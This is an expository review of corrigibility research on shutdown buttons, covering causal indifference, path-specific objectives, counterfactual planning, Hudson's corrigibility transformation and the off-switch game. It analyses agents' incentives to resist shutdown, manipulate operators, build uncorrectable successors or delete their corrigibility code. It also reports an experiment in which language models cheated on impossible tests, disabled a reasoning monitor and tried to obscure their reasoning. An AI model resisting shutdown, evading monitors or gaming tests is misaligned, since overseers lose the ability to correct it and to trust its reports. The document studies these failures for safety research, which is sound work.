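Disbelief works well when pure chance decides whether an event happens, and a shutdown button seemed to rule this out. In 2016 Taylor described a construction that brings chance back in. A hidden three-sided die acts on the button:

- With a tiny probability ε, the die shows "hold", and a mechanism keeps the button up however hard anyone pushes it.
- With the same probability ε, it shows "push", and the mechanism pushes the button down.
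- Otherwise it shows a blank, and the button works normally.

The agent can see the button but not the die. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its utility function is

U = 0.7 · U_N if the die shows "hold"

U = 0.3 · U_S if the die shows "push"

U = 0 if the die is blank

The two mechanisms do physically what the do-operator does on paper, so the expected utility of a first action is

E[U; a_1] = ε · (0.7 · E[U_N | do(no press); a_1] + 0.3 · E[U_S | do(press); a_1])

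The factor ε is the same for every plan, so it does not affect which plan the agent chooses. The agent has no reason to push the button or guard it, because whether the button is physically pushed makes no difference in the only cases that count in the agent's calculation.

The agent still obeys the button. If it sees that the button is down, it can rule out "hold", and its score on a blank is zero whatever it does. Only U_S can still affect its score, so it maximises U_S. If the button is up, the same reasoning leaves only U_N. Before it knows which function will apply, the agent maximises the weighted average of the two. It will tend to gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen the button.

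Carey and Everitt call this approach causal indifference, and it gives the right answer for the coin. The coin has an even chance of landing heads whether or not the agent builds the arm, so U_N is worth 5 with the button held up, and U_S is worth 5 with the button pushed down. Both plans are worth 0.7 · 5 + 0.3 · 5 = 5, so the agent won't give up anything to build the arm.

On the building site, suppose for now that moving the button by outside force has no side effects. The four plans then come out as follows:

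| Plan | U_N with the button held up | U_S with the button pushed down | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work plainly | 10 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Discourage pressing | 9 | 5 | 7.8 |
| Provoke pressing | 9 | 5 | 7.8 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 10.1 | 0 | 7.07 |

The agent chooses to work plainly. Discouraging a press and provoking one have the same value, although the probability of a press is 0.05 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The successor plan ranks last because nothing makes up for what it loses in U_S. This is the main advantage over the compensation term, and Carey and Everitt turned it into a formal guarantee.

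The scale of U_S matters again, because the agent keeps the stop command only if the value of a complete shutdown under U_S is above 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23. If that value is 5, the agent would give up as much as 2.1 units of U_N for the stop command, which matches the benchmark when the actual probability of a press is 0.3. Because the weights are fixed, the agent cannot lower this limit by reassuring its operators, but the limit also stays the same when a press really is unlikely. If the actual probability were 1 per cent, the benchmark limit would be about 0.05 units, and the agent would still give up as much as 2.1.

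Setting the weight on U_N close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference in which the agent still neglects successors. If the weights are instead set to the real probabilities, they depend on the agent's own plan, and the result is again Olah and Taylor's stable actions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke generalise the construction to any pair of events that stand in for "press" and "no press". The agent must be unable to influence either event and must never be able to rule out both. Each event must be no more likely than the case it stands for, even if the agent makes that case as unlikely as it can. The events must also be independent of the rewards attached to them. Under these conditions, the agent follows the reward for a press once a press is certain, and the other reward once a press is impossible.

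In their wristband example, random ID checks take the place of the die. The robot receives a reward for serving a drink only if a human checked that guest, and the reward is 1 if the guest had valid ID and −1 if not. As with disbelief, this stops the robot from giving everyone a wristband.

### Bad bets

In the agent's calculation, whether the button goes down has nothing to do with whether anybody wants to press it. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that people intend to press the button, and that in reality they almost always succeed. The agent chooses as if it believed something quite different:

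| Case | Real probability | Weight in the agent's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| People intend to press, button goes down | about 0.3 | 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09 |
| People intend to press, button stays up | about 0 | 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Nobody intends to press, button goes down | about 0 | 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Nobody intends to press, button stays up | about 0.7 | 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 |

The overall probability of a press is correct at 0.3, but the correlation has disappeared. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the button goes down although nobody meant to press it, and the payment counts equally under U_N and U_S. The agent would pay up to 0.21 for the ticket, but if the die shows "push" one time in a million, the ticket's real chance of paying out is 0.7 in a million.

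A second ticket could pay 1 if people try to press the button and it stays up. The agent values this ticket at 0.21 as well. A seller with ordinary beliefs could charge 0.2 for each, and the agent would pay 0.4 for two tickets that will almost certainly never pay out. An insurance company that meant no harm would still sell the agent a policy against the button moving by itself.

The agent's response to an offer can also depend on its wording. Suppose people are certain to press the button, and the agent can give up 1 unit of U_N now in return for 2 units later if the button's signal reads "not pressed". The agent calculates as if the button were held up, in which case the signal would read "not pressed", so it counts a gain of 1 and accepts, but it actually loses 1. If the agent would instead get the 2 units only if nobody tries to press the button, it declines, because holding the button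 up does not stop people from trying.

For the same reason, the agent ignores warnings about the button. A reader commenting on Olah and Taylor's post imagined an agent that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, people press the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 2, but only if they press, and a staple is worth 1, but only if they don't. An agent that used the coin would make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, for an average of 1.5. This agent always makes paperclips and averages 1, because it calculates as if the button were set by intervention, independently of the coin.

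Another participant thought this was the intended result, since the coin matters only through its link to the button and the agent is supposed to ignore effects through the button. The reader answered that a well-designed agent would respond to signs that a shutdown is coming, for instance by bringing its work into a safe state early, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. That seems reasonable. If the operators of the building site are running towards the button, the agent should lower whatever the crane is carrying, but fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give it no extra reason to do so.

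### What people do when the button fails

The other problem with causal indifference resembles the one in Holtman's second factory world. People who press the button and see the agent carry on will try to stop it by other means, such as bombs. This reaction reduces U_N in the cases where the die shows "hold", which almost never happen but carry a weight of 0.7 in the agent's calculation.

The four-plan table left this reaction out. Suppose that people who press the button and see it fail destroy the site, so that U_N drops to 0. Under plain work, people try to press with probability 0.3, so the expected U_N with the button held up is 0.7 · 10 = 7, and the whole plan is worth 0.7 · 7 + 0.3 · 5 = 6.4. If the agent can lock everybody out of the site beforehand at a loss of 1 unit of U_N, that plan is worth 0.7 · 9 + 0.3 · 5 = 7.8. The agent therefore locks people out to prevent an attack that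 would almost certainly never have happened.

Discouraging a press also becomes attractive. The chance that people try to press falls to 0.05, so U_N with the button held up is worth 0.95 · 9 = 8.55, and the plan is worth about 7.5. The agent is indifferent to the button itself, but it has regained a motive to manipulate the people who might press it. The real values of U_N without a press and U_S after one have not changed, so this motive violates the no-incentive condition as well as the accurate-belief condition.

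The designers could ask people not to use force if the button fails, but this safeguard would be brittle, and people might not comply. They could also intervene further back, on people's decision to press. The agent would then plan for operators who are content and operators who want it to stop, and the button would work in both cases. But this moves the false independence to an earlier point in the causal chain, because the agent would treat the operators' decision as unrelated to anything they had seen. It would plan as if operators who had just watched a crane collapse were no more likely than before to want a shutdown.

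According to Taylor, both problems arise because the agent ignores the blank side of the die, which covers almost all of the real probability, and so has strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. Taylor suspected that a better solution would avoid causal interventions, but was unsure whether such a solution exists.

### Blocking one causal path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the same idea beyond buttons and to agents that act over many steps. It divides the agent's surroundings into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A part is delicate if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it and an agent could easily damage it by deliberate action, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent should pursue its reward without using Z as a means.

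To achieve this, the designers choose a default action, ā, and work out how Z would develop after it. They then score each real action a by

E[U with action a, and with Z as it would have been after ā]

The action a can still affect the reward through S, but not through Z. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this score has no incentive to control Z. Their proof uses a causal diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent can have an incentive to control Z only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through Z to its reward, and the new objective removes every such chain.

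They illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the objective fixes the person's position with do(position = path), the agent plans as if pushing would not clear the short way, so it takes the long way.

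If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acted at random 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. It earned 1.43 on average, against 1 for an agent that made no random moves. Similarly, an agent with a switch can respond to a real press without having had a reason to prevent the press.

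Everything depends on which values the designers give Z. Farquhar and colleagues list three options:

- Simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy.
- Use a rule for how Z usually develops.
- Freeze Z as it is now.

Whichever value the designers choose for the switch, it must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Carey and Everitt describe both kinds of indifference as ways of fixing this value. Utility indifference sets the instruction to "carry on", while causal indifference gives some weight to each instruction. If the switch is fixed as unpressed, the agent again has no reason to make sure its successors respond to the switch.

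A default policy can also prevent people from controlling the agent with the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent whose reward depends on whether an event would have happened if the agent had always followed the default. The agent can't influence whether the event would have happened, but they point out that people in the real world can't use the event to control the agent either. Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids this problem to the extent that it starts each new calculation from the real present state.

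An agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, whose tastes drift towards whatever they see. When users' preferences were treated as the delicate part, the new objective slowed the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still changed, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method makes an agent safe only if Z is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem.

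They relate this to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). If Z is statistically linked to what the agent wants, the agent may systematically push Z in one direction even though it has no incentive to control it. For example, an agent on the building site might write short progress reports because they save time, and so leave its operators with too little information to know when to press.

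The method is also hard to apply because designers generally cannot determine by experiment how much of an action's effect travels along a particular path when there is more than one time step. They need a simulator or additional assumptions about how the variables interact.

### Learning in one world and planning in another

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds the intervention into the agent's structure. The agent learns as accurate a model of its surroundings as it can from everything it observes. For each decision, it copies this model into a "planning world" that its designers have altered. It finds the best action there and carries it out in the real world, which Holtman calls the "learning world".

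For a stop button, the designers give the button no effect in the planning world. People there may still press it, but the agent carries on. The planning agent therefore has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, and the real agent copies its actions. In the real world, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing once somebody presses the button. The same rule applies when a time limit runs out, or if the agent expects to achieve more utility than a set limit, which guards against a sudden growth in its power.

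Holtman treats the input terminal in the same way. Suppose the agent can either make paperclips, for a reward of 10 per step, or use the terminal to upload a new reward function that gives 10^10000 per step. If it plans with an accurate model, it uploads the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. In the altered planning world, the present reward function scores every future step, whatever is uploaded later. The agent would then lose a reward of 10 by uploading and gain nothing, so it makes paperclips.

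This agent behaves exactly like the one Holtman built in 2020 with a balancing term, so it has the same faults. But a reader can see that this agent is indifferent by looking for paths from its actions to its reward in the diagram, whereas showing this for the earlier design required long proofs.

The planning world also contains simulated people who react to an agent that won't stop. A planning agent may find that it can get more paperclips by threatening them, and that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. Holtman notes that this motive disappears if people win every race to the button in the planning world. Giving the simulated people powerful weapons to deter the agent could backfire for the terminal agent, since those people have no working terminal and may attack. Holtman suggests instead leaving some of the weapons that people really have out of the planning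 world, so that the agent does not prepare for them.

The problem of successors remains unsolved. Nothing in the planning world responds to the button, so a successor that obeys the button has no advantage in that world. The limit on expected utility may stop the main agent before it finishes building a powerful successor, but it does not stop a successor that is already running. Causal indifference handles successors better, because the agent plans for both states of the button.

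Keeping an accurate model for learning does not satisfy the accurate-belief condition, because the agent chooses with the altered model. Suppose people on the building site will press with probability 0.3, and someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 unit of U_N if they press and the agent is still working an hour later. In the planning world, the agent always keeps working after a press, so it would pay up to 0.3 units for the ticket. In reality the ticket never pays, and the agent's learned model contains enough information to work this out.

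Holtman rejects the idea that such an agent is irrational. Only the planning agent has the reward function for paperclips, and one could describe the real agent as maximising a function that equals 1 whenever it does what its design prescribes. That is correct, but such a function exists for any behaviour, including buying the ticket, which is a waste when judged by U_N and U_S.

The separation does have an advantage over deceiving the agent. Taylor and colleagues ruled out designs that depend on a system's ignorance of something it could discover. Holtman's agent can learn everything about its button without becoming harder to stop, because the designers make their change after the learning. They also know exactly which part of the planning world is false, so they can look for bets that the false part makes attractive and keep the agent away from them. If the false belief were in the learned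 model, they could not be sure what else the agent would infer from it.

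## Rewarding actions as if the update had been refused

Holtman's agent plans as if the stop button did nothing, although the real button works. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead lets the agent actually ignore the button. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, but its designers reward it in a way that makes it accept. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, an informal account of the same work, describes the change as replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

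An update here means any change to the agent's goal. Shutdown counts as an update that gives the agent the goal of shutting down immediately. According to Hudson, the method works for nearly any goal and does not make the agent worse at pursuing it.

### Caring only about the present step

An agent is myopic if it maximizes only the reward for its present action, so its discount γ is 0. A myopic agent has little reason to preserve its goal, because the benefits of doing so come later. If its reward depends only on the outside world, it is indifferent to being switched off after the present step.

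Myopic agents are usually bad at long tasks. A builder who cared only about the next minute would never dig foundations. An overseer who thinks ahead can reward steps that look promising, but this recovers only part of the lost performance.

Designers can instead reward each action immediately with Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect under its original goal if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A myopic agent that receives this reward chooses the same actions as a far-sighted agent with the original goal, so it also resists updates in the same way. Q is lower for actions that are likely to lead to a change of goal, and the agent avoids them to get a higher immediate reward.

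Hudson removes this remaining motive by splitting every action into a base action, such as moving left, and a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives during it. The action a_0 means taking base action a and refusing updates, and a_1 means taking a and accepting them. An agent with the original goal would choose to refuse. This would be its only deliberate resistance, because an agent that can refuse updates has no reason to give up anything to stop them from arriving.

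The designers then score both versions of the action by the predicted value of refusing, and add a small constant δ for accepting:

R_C(s, a_0) = Q(s, a_0)

R_C(s, a_1) = Q(s, a_0) + δ

With γ = 0, this is the whole transformed goal. The agent picks the base action that would be best if it refused updates, then accepts them to get δ. It gets δ for deciding to accept, whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. Accepting may sometimes score higher under the original goal, for example if an update also brings new abilities, and the designers can then use the larger of Q(s, a_0) and Q(s, a_1) in both lines.

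### A worked example

One of Hudson's experiments uses a gridworld, a small simulated world made of tiles. The agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a goal tile, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. On the way it must cross a tile that sends a shutdown signal with probability 0.9. The agent can prevent the signal by first pushing a button that disables the tile.

To put numbers on the choice, suppose the agent stands next to the shutdown tile and can reach the goal in five moves. Going back to push the button would add eight moves. If it crosses the tile and refuses the signal, it can expect 32 · 0.95⁴ ≈ 26.1. If it accepts, it reaches the goal only when no signal comes, which is worth 2.6. The detour is worth 32 · 0.95¹² ≈ 17.3 whatever it decides about updates, because the disabled tile sends no signal. The experiment used δ = 8:

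| Action | Value under the original goal | Score under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the tile, refuse | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Cross the tile, accept | 2.6 | 34.1 |
| Go back to the button, refuse | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Go back to the button, accept | 17.3 | 25.3 |

The original goal favours crossing and refusing the update, while the transformed goal favours crossing and accepting it. The size of δ does not affect the choice of route, because the agent can collect δ on either one.

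The table also shows why simpler designs fail. For an agent that can't refuse, crossing the tile is worth 2.6 and going back to disable it is worth 17.3, so the agent disables it. Adding a reward of 2 for an accepted shutdown raises the value of crossing and accepting only to 4.4, so an agent that can refuse still refuses. A reward of 128 raises that value to about 118, but then the agent wants to be shut down. If the first crossing produced no signal, its best plan would be to keep stepping back onto the tile until one came.

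### What the theorems guarantee

Hudson's results cover only "basic" goals, which place no intrinsic value on what goal the agent has, and only updates that people send through designated channels. Designers choose these channels, and *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* recommends having many, such as several buttons, a code phrase, a time limit, and a switch that triggers if somebody disrupts the other channels. The agent may still resist a change made any other way.

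A goal is corrigible in this framework if the agent's best actions would stay the same, in every state, even if designated updates left its goal unchanged. Theorem 3.1 has two parts:

- For every basic goal, the transformed goal is corrigible.
- The transformed agent takes the same base actions as an agent with the original goal, and achieves as much by the standard of that goal until the first update signal arrives. This part requires Condition 1, which is that the agent's goal does not affect how the world responds to its actions, apart from the chance that an update fails to change the goal.

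The first part holds because the score contains only Q(s, a_0) and δ. Q(s, a_0) is calculated as if the update had been refused, so it doesn't depend on what accepted updates would do. Each action's score is therefore the same whether or not designated updates work, and the same actions score highest.

Condition 1 fails if people treat the agent differently because of its goal. Hudson expects such differences to help the transformed agent, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with an agent that accepts correction. A further result shows that when the condition holds, no other corrigible goal does better, judged by the original goal. The transformed agent can also outperform an agent that can't refuse updates, because the transformed agent doesn't use resources to block them.

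Two results concern people who override an action partway through, for example to stop a crane while it is moving. Proposition 3.3 states that the transformed goal is interruptible, meaning it also gives the agent no reason to avoid such overrides. Theorem 3.5 shows that this property is unusual. If an agent's reward depends on the results of its actions, an override can change the reward, so the agent may have a reason to avoid or invite one. The theorem requires a rich set of actions, in which every action has an alternative whose total probability of leading to an update exceeds a certain sum. That sum adds up, over all outcomes without an update, the difference between the two actions' probabilities of producing each outcome. Under this condition, only "non-consequentialist" goals are interruptible, meaning goals whose reward does not depend on what the action brings about. The transformed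 goal qualifies because the agent receives its score after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

The same timing protects against goal tampering, in which an agent changes its goal to one that is easier to satisfy. If training goes slightly wrong and the agent comes to value the output of whatever reward function it currently has, it might replace that function with one that gives higher rewards. Theorem 4.1 rules out this motive, given Condition 1, as long as the mislearned goal is also myopic and gives the same reward as the intended one wherever the agent's goal is intact. The agent has already received its score by the time it changes the function. For the same reason, it gains nothing by making its own predictions more optimistic, an incentive that Hudson identifies as a problem with utility indifference.

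### Agents that create other agents

None of this stops the agent from building a successor that ignores the button. Hudson's two-part extension covers "secondary agents", which include subagents, successors and everything they create in turn. The first part lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of all its secondary agents, again without penalty. An update to one of them then needs the approval of every predecessor that is still active. This removes the advantage of building a successor that resists updates by itself, because the agent already scores its plans as if it could veto every update.

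A successor that obeys may still take more work to build than one that doesn't, so the second part is a penalty, δ_P, for any action on a list of actions that create uncorrectable agents. The penalty must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values of Q, so that no gain can make up for it. Theorem 3.6 proves that the resulting goal is "recursively corrigible", meaning that it is corrigible and that any agents it leads the agent to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Under Condition 1, until the first update signal, the agent also performs as well as one that pursues the original goal with the penalty.

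The theorem takes the list as given. Hudson suggests approximating it in the short term with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would not cover the building-site example, where the agent writes ordinary control software and leaves out the stop command. A longer list could include such software, but an action is either on the list or not, so designers would still have to decide whether the list should cover machinery with a 1 in 100 chance of ignoring a stop command.

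*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* acknowledges that nobody has a comprehensive definition of creating an agent, and expresses the hope that a trained system will learn the category from examples. If the system learns too broad a category, it loses some useful actions but stays safe. The essay also argues that designers could treat successors as a separate problem, along with other drastic and irreversible actions such as starting a war. This separation is reasonable, but it makes the updatability condition depend on a method that does not yet exist. *Simplifying Corrigibility* makes a similar argument about manipulation, and in an online discussion its author accepted that the tools for making an AI's actions low-impact and reversible are still missing.

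### Two gridworld experiments

In practice, designers cannot calculate Q exactly, so Hudson uses an actor-critic system, a neural network in which one output, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts future rewards. For the transformed goal, the critic predicts the rewards that would follow if the agent refused the update, and these predictions become the actor's score.

The full version of the shutdown experiment has two such tiles, each with its own disabling button. One tile is a designated channel and the other is not. The agent should disable the second tile and accept shutdown from the first. Each design went through 64 training runs. In the two test settings where the designated tile was active, the results were:

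| Design | Shutdown accepted, both tiles active | Shutdown accepted, only the designated tile active |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Standard actor-critic | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 1.6% |

The tile sent a signal only 90 per cent of the time, so the transformed agent accepted nearly every shutdown it could. It never refused a signal, and it always reached the goal when the designated tile was off. The agent that could not refuse behaved as the worked example predicts, pushing the button for the designated tile in 62.5 per cent of runs with both tiles active and in 79.7 per cent with only that tile active.

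The agent with the reward of 128 did not seek shutdown, although its incentives favoured doing so. Agents of every design had first practised refusing every signal for 512 episodes, and this one may not have tried accepting often enough to learn that accepting was better. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against large rewards. The theoretical objection that such an agent would learn to seek shutdown with more training is stronger.

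The second experiment tests a change of goal. The agent earns 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it sends an update with probability 0.9. If the agent accepts, a policy that picks only ripe fruit takes over. The agent should pick fruit whether or not it is supervised, and then accept the update.

With fruit on 60 per cent of the tiles around the trees, the standard agent picked supervised fruit freely and refused nearly all updates. The agent that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces per test against the standard agent's 7.82. This also reduced its harvest of ripe fruit from 8.1 to 5.4. The transformed agent ended up updated in 97.7 per cent of tests, only slightly more than an agent that received a large reward for accepting. With fruit on only 20 per cent of those tiles, the gap widened, to 95 per cent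 for the transformed agent and 74 per cent for the agent rewarded for accepting. When the transformed agent stood next to a ripe fruit, it usually picked it, while the agent rewarded for accepting often walked past in search of supervised fruit.

These experiments show that the scoring rule can be learned and that it has the predicted effect in worlds where every channel and button is known. Neither world gives the agent a way to damage the channel by accident, build a successor or influence the person who sends the signal.

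### The test on language models

An August 2026 revision added an experiment with three language models: Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a set of problems whose tests contradict the written specification. A model can pass only by exploiting the tests, for instance by making the program exit before they run. The models were told to exploit the tests, but were also warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and that their code would not be run if the monitor detected cheating.

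Hudson compared three prompts. The first gave the model the goal of passing the tests without getting caught. The second added a command that would disable the monitor. The third kept the command but told the model to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without disabling it.

| Average over the three models | No way to disable | Can disable | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
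| Disabled the monitor | not possible | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to obscure its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models differed widely from the average. With the second prompt, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, Kimi-K2.5 in 87.5 per cent of tasks and GPT-OSS-120B in 32.8 per cent. With the third, only Kimi-K2.5 disabled it, in two tasks out of 64. Kimi-K2.5 also made nearly all the attempts to obscure reasoning. None of these attempts worked, since the monitor caught almost all the cheating under every prompt.

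The drop from 73.4 to 1.0 per cent is large, but the third prompt forbids the behaviour being measured. The experiment had no comparison prompt that kept the ordinary goal and told the model to leave the monitor on, so instruction-following could explain the whole drop. The fall in obscured reasoning is somewhat more informative, because all three prompts told the models that obscuring their thinking could help them avoid detection, and the third did not forbid it. But the third prompt also told the models to think as though they would disable the monitor, and it omitted the words about not getting caught, which had given them a reason to hide their thinking.

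The experiment shows that current models can understand a one-sentence version of the goal and separate its two parts, since they kept cheating on the tests, as the original goal required, but left the monitor running. The experiment cannot show that training on the transformed reward would produce a model with this goal, or that a model with its own reasons to avoid shutdown would follow the prompt. Hudson suggests that training would teach the goal more robustly and leaves testing this to future experiments.

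### The building site and the coin

The transformation resembles utility indifference, because both base the agent's choice on what it would achieve without a change of objective. But they treat the cases with a press differently. On the building site, let r(a_1) be the expected value of U_N if somebody presses the button and the agent refuses to stop. Leaving out the constant bonus, the transformed agent scores a first action by

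(1 − q(a_1)) · v_N(a_1) + q(a_1) · r(a_1)

The compensated agent counts only v_N(a_1), so it can raise its valuation by arranging for presses to coincide with bad news. The transformed agent keeps the bad news in its calculation. In the coin example, it imagines refusing the press that follows tails, but U_N is still 0. The coin is worth 5 with or without the arm, so the agent has no reason to build the arm. Reassuring the operators when the ground is firm and alarming them when it is soft is worth 0.5 · 13 + 0.5 · 5 = 9, less than the 10 from plain work. This is an advance because it removes the agent's motive to manage the news and doesn't require a hidden die.

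It works as long as a refused press has no further consequences. Suppose, as before, that people destroy the site if the agent ignores the button, so that r = 0. Including the penalty for uncorrectable successors, the scores are:

| Plan | Refusal has no consequences, no penalty | Refusal has no consequences, penalty of 2 | People destroy the site after a refusal, penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
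| Work plainly | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Discourage pressing | 9 | 9 | 8.55 |
| Provoke pressing | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 10.1 | 8.1 | −0.93 |

In the last column, the agent discourages pressing to avoid an attack that would never happen, because the agent would have accepted the update. Holtman's second factory world has the same fault. Theorem 3.1 still holds because it compares worlds that differ only in the effects of accepted updates, and the attack follows a refused update. An agent can therefore be corrigible by Hudson's definition and still violate the no-incentive condition.

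*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* considers the related worry that an imperfect refusal leaves some incentive to prevent updates. Suppose the agent thinks that one refusal in ten will fail and that U_N is then 0. Plain work is worth 9.7. If discouraging a press lowered U_N by only 0.1, discouraging it would be worth about 9.85, so the agent would do that instead. The essay proposes also assuming, when predicting rewards, that the refusal succeeds. This assumption is harmless when refusals nearly always succeed. But if people usually respond with force and the designers count that as a failed refusal, the assumption excludes most of the cases with a press, and the agent goes back to managing the news.

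### Keeping the channel open

The first column of the table shows that the basic transformation fails the updatability condition because, like the compensation term, it favours the successor that ignores the button. The penalty corrects this for actions on the list, but damage to the switch itself is a separate problem. Hudson notes that the agent has no strict reason to avoid actions that block updates without reducing its reward, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channels would reduce it.

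The problem is worse when an action that blocks updates also brings a small benefit, because the agent then prefers that action. If the agent can save 0.1 by reusing the cable that connects the button, it will do so. It still collects δ, which rewards the decision to accept the update rather than a working connection. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect and suggests combining the transformation with methods that make agents cautious.

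The agent also has no reason to preserve the code that makes it accept updates. Suppose it could save 0.1 by deleting that code. The score is calculated as if the agent's later self will pursue the original goal and refuse updates, so the deletion raises the score by 0.1. Theorem 4.1 does not prevent this, because the gain comes from the saving and not from a more generous goal. Holtman's balancing term does give the agent a reason to protect its shutdown function. To get the same protection here, designers would have to add such deletions to the list of penalised actions.

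### Beliefs about refusals that never come

*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* stresses that the method does not trick the agent. The agent can know exactly how its button works and what its actions will do, and the option to refuse the update is real. This is an advantage over designs that rely on very unlikely events, where a prediction may depend on bizarre possibilities.

Even so, the agent chooses its base actions as if it were going to refuse updates, when it isn't. Like Holtman's planning agent, it would give up as much as 0.3 units of U_N for a worthless ticket that yields a reward only if it is still working an hour after a press. It also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown it expects, or to keep equipment that only its next goal will need. By the standard of U_N and U_S, it fails the accurate-belief condition. Hudson relies on the original goal, which designers then transform,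 to cover safe stopping and keeping people informed. But rewarding a safe stop in the original goal has no effect if the score is calculated as if the agent never stops.

The critic also needs evidence for its predictions. When no update signal arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so the critic can learn about both from either one. After a signal, it can learn what refusal leads to only if the agent sometimes refuses. Some refusals must therefore continue, although the essay includes a conjecture that their frequency could fall to zero over time. If each refusal is independent, people can repeat an important request. With a 5 per cent chance of refusal, the chance that the agent refuses three requests in a row is 1 in 8,000.

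Occasional refusals give only limited evidence, however. The score assumes that the agent refuses this update and every later one, but in training it refuses once and then usually accepts. The critic therefore has to estimate the effects of repeated refusal from single refusals, and people who would tolerate one ignored request might react very differently to the twentieth. A more basic risk is that the agent has a working way to ignore its operators, which it can use against them if training instils the wrong goal.

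A critic may also have an incentive to distort the choice of action, since it can become more accurate by steering the actor towards actions with predictable results. Hudson proposes making two critics compete, with one gaining exactly what the other loses, so that neither benefits from changing which action the actor takes.

In the online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that learning Q before applying the transformation requires many training steps in an environment where the agent can resist, which seems feasible only in simulation. The reply was that a pretrained model already knows much about the world, which shortens this stage, and that training any advanced system outside a simulation is dangerous. That reply is fair, but the transformation adds to the danger because the agent has to practice refusing updates.

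The same reader questioned whether trained systems would be causal decision theorists, as the proofs assume, and whether they pursue reward at all. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about what it does at other times might look beyond its immediate score. The reply proposed training models to reason causally but admitted that this might not be robust. It also argued that models that don't pursue goals have less reason to resist updates, and that the transformed reward reinforces accepting them anyway. The essay adds that networks may be myopic by default and develop long-term goals only if training favours them. That argument is weaker for a model that has already learned to plan ahead, and the essay recommends starting as early in training as possible, before the model can learn a goal that leads it to resist updates.

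## Agents that are uncertain about their own objective

Hudson's agent accepts updates because its designers reward it for doing so. Another approach tries to make accepting correction useful to the agent itself. The agent's one permanent objective is to do what people want, but it doesn't know what that is and has to infer it from their behaviour. If people press the switch, they have probably seen something wrong with the agent's plan, so the press changes the agent's beliefs but not its objective.

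Researchers call the formal version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The state of the world is s, the human's and robot's actions are a_H and a_R, and θ is the human's goal, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both players maximise the expected total of R over time, discounting later rewards.

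Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might later hold. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the AssistanceZero system with the first scalable method, which helped effectively in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question of shutdown to a single decision. The robot has a plan that is worth U_a to the human. U_a may be negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over its value. It can do one of three things:

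- Act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U_a.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by announcing the plan and waiting. The human then either lets the plan go ahead, for U_a, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Let π(U_a) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth U_a. Compared with the better of the other two options, deferring is worth

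Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

A rational human allows the plan if U_a is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring therefore gives the robot U_a when U_a is positive and 0 otherwise, so on average it does at least as well as always acting or always switching off. This is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

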